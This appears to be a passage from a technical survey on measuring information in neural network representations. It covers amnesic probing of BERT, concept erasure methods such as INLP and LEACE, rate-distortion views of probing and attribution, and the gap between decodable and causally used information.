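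Training can have opposing effects that cancel, so a near-zero difference between trained and random layers doesn't mean that training changed nothing. In ResNet50, the two differed by only 0.003 on average. But giving a random layer the trained layer's singular vectors, which determine the directions it reads and writes, raised recovery by 0.035, while making its units active as often as the trained layer's lowered recovery by 0.022.

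Randomising only the layers above a language model's trained embeddings tests what those layers learned. Randomising the embeddings as well removes the similarities between related words, so a probe may do worse even if the layers above contributed nothing.

### Models with a known mechanism

A measurement should also be correct on a model whose workings the analyst knows. Guan and colleagues tested this with a sequence-reversal task, and Ma and colleagues with deliberately damaged networks. A similar test for any language model is to replace one word's embedding with a constant. Every layer above should then contain no information about that word beyond what can be inferred from the other words. The learned noise on the original embedding should grow to its upper limit, because the network no longer uses that embedding.

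An exact calculation is possible in small enough cases. Spiridonov and colleagues passed black-and-white image patches of nine pixels, which have at most 512 possible values, through small encoders with added noise, then calculated both the retained information and the best possible reconstruction. Across encoders, the rank correlation between retained information and reconstruction quality was 0.97 with an ideal decoder, but 0.85 with a linear one.

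The linear decoder did much worse on the most important comparison, between encoders trained for a task and random ones. It put these pairs in the right order only 67.8 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for the ideal decoder and 50 per cent for guessing. An analyst who had checked only the overall correlation of 0.85 would have trusted the method too much.

Even an ideal decoder can rank layers differently from mutual information, because the share of variation it recovers depends mostly on the parts of the input that vary most. As an invented example, let the input be two independent Gaussian numbers with variances of 100 and 1:

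| Layer | Noise variance on the first number | Noise variance on the second number | Information | Share of variation recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | not passed on | 5.0 bits | 0.99 |
| B | 10 | 0.001 | 6.7 bits | 0.91 |

Layer B retains more information than layer A, but a decoder recovers more of the variation from layer A. Spiridonov and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in Gaussian models based on real image layers. In 6 of 16 comparisons, the two measures ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders.

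### Whether the model uses the information

Even a correct measurement doesn't show that the model uses what a layer retains. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test this by removing a property from BERT's hidden states and measuring how much worse it predicts words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from every hidden state the directions that the probe uses.
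3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered states to BERT's output layer and measure its accuracy.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original states and compare.

This procedure for removing a property is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. These are the results at BERT's last layer when it had to predict a masked word, with all accuracies in per cent:

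| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
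| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The strongest evidence that BERT uses the information it encodes is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 2.4. A probe could also identify the start of a phrase with 85.5 per cent accuracy, but BERT's predictions hardly depended on this information at the last layer, though BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

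BERT's mistakes also support this interpretation. After information about the 12 parts of speech was removed, its accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent on nouns. It often replaced words such as "and" and "of" with nouns or verbs, which suggests that it no longer had information about what kind of word belonged there.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but this table doesn't support that. With masking, targeted and random removal each took out 820 directions over repeated rounds. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so both removals destroyed everything. Without masking, accuracy was 12.3 per cent after random removal and 7.1 per cent after targeted removal, but this difference is weak evidence because each removed 738 directions.

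The main objection to the method is that removing one property also damages others. Elazar and colleagues responded by giving BERT the correct label again and retraining its output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent, compared with 57.0 before the removal. The label can therefore make up for the damage. But it is also a strong hint about the masked word that BERT did not originally have, so it could hide the loss of other properties.

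*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) strengthens the objection, at least against INLP. In two of the three cases it tested, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property with INLP. This never happened with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE. The model also recovered better with the newer methods in all three cases when it was given the correct labels. Amnesic probing therefore seems sound as an idea, but older results need repeating with a more precise removal method.

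### Removing less

Mean projection removes the direction between the average hidden states of two groups, such as nouns and verbs. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also takes into account how the entries of the hidden state vary together. With μ for the average hidden state and Σ for the covariance matrix, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its formula in essentially this form:

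$$s' = s - \Sigma^{1/2}P\,(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}(s-\mu).$$

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average from the hidden state, then rescales the result so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The matrix *P* picks out the part that separates the groups. That part is then returned to its original scale and subtracted from the hidden state. This removes at most one direction for a property with two values, whereas INLP removed 35 directions for the property of being at the start of a phrase.

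Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated entries, and nouns average (2, 1) while equally common verbs average (0, 1). LEACE sets the first entry to 1 for every word. *LEACE* (2023) also describes a version that changes hidden states less but needs each word's label. Here, it subtracts 1 from the first entry for every noun and adds 1 for every verb, which preserves the differences among nouns.

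After either version, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that doesn't use the hidden state. A non-linear probe may still do better. For example, if verbs are always at 0 and nouns are equally often at −1 and 1, both classes already average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But the absolute value still identifies every noun, and a later layer could compute it.

Elazar and colleagues saw this kind of recovery with INLP. Using unmasked text, they removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, then probed the layers above for it. Removal lowered the probes' accuracy by only about 6 to 13 points. So if removing a property from an early layer has little effect on the output, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

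*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes removing a property overall from removing it within each class of a task. Suppose nouns average 1 and verbs −1 in positive reviews, and the reverse in negative ones. If all four groups are the same size, nouns and verbs have the same overall average, so LEACE does nothing, but a linear probe can still separate nouns from verbs within the positive reviews.

The SPLINCE method removes a property in the same linear sense as LEACE while preserving the covariance between the hidden state and a chosen task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) expresses both methods as constraints on the same kind of covariance. SPLINCE reduces unwanted damage to task performance, but this makes it a poor test, on its own, of whether the model uses the property. If the model relies on the property because it helps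 predict the task label, preserving the covariance with that label may also preserve the effect the analyst wants to measure.

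## How far probing, attribution and compression are one theory

Learned noise, bottleneck attribution and the information plane all involve a trade-off between how much information is kept and how much error is allowed. Researchers can report all three in bits, but the measures differ in what the information is about and where the error occurs. Their results can therefore be consistent without fitting on a single scale.

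### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. An MP3 file, to take an example from *Learning is Forgetting*, saves space by leaving out frequencies that people typically cannot hear. The rate is the number of bits kept, and the distortion is the resulting error. For an input *X*, a reconstruction *X̂* and a measure of error *d*, the rate-distortion function is

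$$R(D) = \min\left\{\,I(X;\hat{X}) \;:\; \text{average of } d(X,\hat{X}) \text{ is at most } D\,\right\}.$$

The rate-distortion function gives the smallest number of bits needed to rebuild the input with an average error of at most *D*. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that mutual information here is the rate needed to describe the reconstruction.

For a Gaussian number with variance σ² and squared error, *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, gives the standard result:

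$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}, \qquad 0 < D \le \sigma^2.$$

If the variance is 1, an average squared error *D* of 1/4 takes 1 bit and an error of 1/16 takes 2 bits. Each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value. The learned-noise measure follows the same rule in a linear layer, with λ in place of *D*.

### The measures side by side

The rate is *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*X̂*), and *H*(*X*) is fixed, so keeping as few bits as possible means leaving as much uncertainty about *X* as possible. The learned-noise measure of Guan and colleagues does this for a single sentence by searching for the highest-entropy noise that changes the hidden state by only a limited amount. Its error is therefore measured in the hidden state, not in the words or the prediction.

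Bottleneck attribution also works on a single input, but its rate is the information that passes through a noisy layer, and its error is the loss on the model's prediction.

The information bottleneck averages over a whole corpus. Its rate is *I*(*X*;*S*), and its error is the information about the output that the hidden state lacks:

$$I(X;Y) - I(S;Y).$$

*Learning is Forgetting* calls *I*(*S*;*Y*) itself the distortion, but a distortion should fall as predictions improve, and *I*(*S*;*Y*) rises. The information plane also only shows where a trained layer lies, without minimising anything, while the learned-noise and bottleneck methods search for the best noise.

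Variational codelength resembles the bottleneck's loss, since both add a KL divergence to a prediction loss. The KL term in codelength counts bits about the probe's weights, while the one in the bottleneck counts bits about the input. Codelength also needs no coefficient to balance its two terms, because both measure parts of the same message in bits. Usable information has no rate term, because it limits the kind of decoder instead of the number of bits.

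| Measure | Information term | Error term | Inputs | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise | Uncertainty about each word | Movement of the hidden state | One | An ideal observer of a blurred hidden state, approximated with Gaussian noise |
| Bottleneck attribution | Bits that pass a noisy layer | Loss on the model's prediction | One | The model's own later layers |
| Information plane | Bits about the input | Missing bits about the output | A corpus | Ideal, but usually limited to clusters or bins |
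| Codelength | Bits that describe the probe | Loss on a property's labels | A labelled dataset | A probe that learns from the labels |
| Usable information | None | Loss on a property's labels | A labelled dataset | The best probe in a stated family |

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) explicitly formulated attribution as a rate-distortion problem in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. For a given input, they look for the smallest set of features that keeps a classifier's score nearly constant when random values replace the other features. Their practical version mixes each feature with noise in an adjustable proportion, as bottleneck attribution does with the entries of a hidden state. But they define the rate as the number of features kept, so a feature with 8 bits of entropy adds no more to the rate than a feature with 1 bit.

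They also proved that finding the smallest set is extremely hard in the worst case. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*<sup>1−α</sup> of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. Keeping every feature achieves a factor of *d*, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a result much better than that. The proof uses networks built to make the problem hard, and trained models may be easier. Still, an attribution method may find a sufficient set of words without finding the smallest one.

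### Three bits and several answers

A toy model shows how the measures can give different results for the same layer. Let the input be three independent fair bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hidden state is (*a*, *a* xor *b*), where *a* xor *b* is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The output is *a*.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How much of the input does the layer retain? | 2 of 3 bits |
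| How much must the layer pass on for the prediction? | 1 bit |
| How much can a linear probe learn about *b*? | 0 bits |
| How much can an unrestricted probe learn about *b*? | 1 bit |

The layer drops *c* but keeps enough to work out *a* and *b*. The output needs only the first entry, so a bottleneck can replace the second with noise. If the output may be wrong 11 per cent of the time, 0.5 bits are enough. To find *b*, a probe has to compute whether the two entries differ. A linear probe can only guess, while an unrestricted probe gets *b* right every time.

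These results are consistent. The layer retains two bits, including the one the prediction needs. The linear probe's score of zero means that a linear decoder cannot find *b*, not that the layer has lost it.

Codelength also includes the bits needed while the probe learns. Suppose Bob's probe keeps a separate tally of labels for each of the four hidden states, starting with one imaginary label of each kind. If each state occurs 250 times, Alice needs about 32 bits to send 1,000 labels for *b*. She would need 1,000 bits if Bob had no hidden states, and still about 1,000 if he used a linear probe.

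### The case for a common account

Mutual information, usable information and codelength all come from the log loss of a predictor. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) writes mutual information as the amount by which a representation lowers the best possible predictor's expected log loss. If the predictor is restricted to a given family, this reduction is the usable information. If the predictor has to learn as the labels arrive, its accumulated loss is the online codelength. The paper uses this connection to relate usable information to compression.

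Under a shared account, researchers also have to state their assumptions. Two people who disagree about whether the toy layer contains *b* may only be assuming different decoders, in which case naming the decoders resolves the disagreement.

Results from one approach can then limit what another can find. Hewitt and colleagues note that if a probe can be any function, two representations are equally useful when a one-to-one mapping turns one into the other. The states (*a*, *a* xor *b*) and (*a*, *b*) are such a pair, so any difference between their probing scores must come from the probe.

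Pimentel and Cotterell prove that their learning agent can't get more information from a representation than the true mutual information. They assume that the agent's guess without the representation is at least as close to the true label frequencies as the average of its guesses with it. Otherwise, a poor starting guess could make the improvement from using the representation look too large.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* connects probing with inversion. It treats two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the task that the other lacks. For an ideal decoder, similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any task whose answer follows from the detailed one. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, so two layers with the same information about the input also have the same information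 about every property that can be computed from it. Similarity on a less detailed task does not guarantee similarity on a more detailed one. For example, a layer that kept only *a* would match the toy layer for predicting *a*, but not for reconstructing the input.

The paper also gives an information-theoretic meaning to model stitching, in which researchers train a map from one network's layer to the upper layers of another. If the stitched network has a higher loss than the second network alone, the difference is the usable information that the first network's layer lacks. Each stitch tests only one direction, so showing that two layers are equivalent requires a good map each way.

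Other claims to unify the field are narrower than they sound. Guan and colleagues wanted one measure for all neurons, layers and models, and Li and colleagues wanted one for both words and phrases. Ma and colleagues do connect their noise measure to the information bottleneck, describing it as related to *I*(*X*;*S*) but restricted to a small range of hidden states around one input, which makes it easier to compute.

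*Learning is Forgetting* claims to offer a unified framing of how large language models learn, and criticises probing as removed from the representations themselves. Probing seems closer to the paper's own approach than this criticism implies, since a probe trained to tell preferred from rejected responses would estimate the same kind of quantity as the paper's preference information.

### Bits that cannot be added or compared

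Two numbers with the same unit can't always be meaningfully added. In the toy model, a linear probe gets 1 bit about *a* and 0 bits about *b*, but a linear probe that sorts the pair (*a*, *b*) into four classes can get the full 2 bits. The four hidden states are the corners of a square, and a linear probe can assign each corner to its own class. It fails on *b* alone because opposite corners have the same value of *b*.

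This also limits the connection between detailed and simpler tasks. With linear probes, (*a*, *a* xor *b*) and (*a*, *b*) are equally good for identifying the pair, but only (*a*, *b*) reveals *b* when *b* is the whole task. A probe that identifies the pair can find *b* by adding the probabilities of two classes, whereas a linear probe for *b* cannot do this addition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* extends its results to limited decoders provided their families are coherent, and this example shows why such a condition is necessary.

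Learned noise divides the information among the inputs in yet another way. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the hidden state becomes (*a*, *ab*). With λ = 0.02 and σ<sub>S</sub>² = 1 as before, the noise settles at about 0.071 for *a* and 0.100 for *b*, while *c* can take as much noise as the implementation allows. By this measure the layer retains half a bit more of *a* than of *b*, even though the hidden state determines both exactly, because *a* affects both entries and *b* affects only one.

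Published frameworks have the same problem when they combine estimators. Zhu and Rudzicz describe an explanation as a communication channel and score it by its information about the input and about the label. These are the axes of the information plane, applied to an explanation instead of a layer. But they estimate the first with InfoNCE, which gives a lower bound on mutual information, and the second with usable information, which they say is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The two scores are therefore not comparable, even though both are in nats.

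### Information and the computation that uses it

The more serious objection is that amounts of information do not determine what a model computes. If the toy layer stays the same but the model outputs *b* instead of *a*, it has to compare two entries instead of copying one. Yet the retained information, the usable information about *b* and the codelength of *b* are all unchanged, because the hidden state is the same.

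Flipping the second entry shows the difference between the two models. The output never changes in the model that outputs *a*, although a linear probe can read *a* xor *b* perfectly from that entry. The output always changes in the model that outputs *b*, although the entry alone contains no information about *b*.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both patterns in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing these vectors changed the prediction even though probes found little information about the count in them. The paper doesn't recommend using interventions instead of probes. An intervention shows that a vector affects the prediction, but not whether it contains the count or some intermediate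 result.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on information measures. The researchers built ten systems with agreed explanations, made broken versions of each explanation, and tested whether more than thirty metrics, including probing accuracy and the information bottleneck objective, could distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones. Only causal metrics did so reliably, and only if they also tested the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. For example, to check the explanation "the output copies *a*" in the toy model, one would change the first entry to see whether the output follows, then change the second to see whether the output stays the same.

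Their own metric passed every test and could give stable results with as few as 30 interventions. They designed the metric and the benchmark together, so an independent benchmark would be a stronger test. Most of the information measures were also not designed for the task they failed. Their failure shows that they can't validate a causal explanation, not that they measure information incorrectly. The result is therefore consistent with information-theoretic probing, and Tiago Pimentel, who led much of that work, is one of the paper's authors.

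Several other papers from 2026 take a similar position. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes between information that a decoder could extract and information that later computations use, and recommends removing or changing the information to find out whether it is used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further and doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's components produce its behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* applies the distinction to the question of whether information in a network during training is enough to match two checkpoints that will respond alike to a disturbance.

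### Compressing the explanation

Another way to answer the objection is to apply rate-distortion theory to a description of the computation instead of to the hidden state. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide a model into parts and require the explanation of those parts to be consistent with the model's behaviour. They then look for an explanation that is both simple and faithful, with complexity as the rate and unfaithfulness as the distortion. They derive a condition under which compressing the model's structure guarantees explanations that are more concise and closer to human concepts.

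*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a lower limit on such compression. For a model *f* and an allowed error δ, the length κ<sub>*f*</sub>(δ) of the shortest explanation satisfies

$$\kappa_f(\delta) \ge R_f(\delta) - O(1),$$

where *R<sub>f</sub>*(δ) is the minimum number of bits needed to represent the model with that error, and *O*(1) is an unspecified constant. This is nearly a restatement of the definition, and it gives no figure for any particular language model. It does make clear that a very short explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong.

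A short description may also be hard to understand. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The paper proves that, at a fixed reconstruction error, moving closer to this ideal raises the rate (the number of bits needed to encode the features), because concepts that often occur together take fewer bits to encode as one feature. For example, if two concepts always appear together, in 10 per cent of texts, a combined feature takes 0.47 bits per text, while encoding the two separately takes 0.94.

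That result is in tension with the idea that compression leads to human concepts, but it doesn't refute Gauderis and colleagues, whose guarantee depends on an additional condition. The practical question is how often real models meet that condition. Even a readable dictionary wouldn't settle whether its features cause the model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that neither accurate reconstruction nor interpretability guarantees that features are useful for controlling what a model does.
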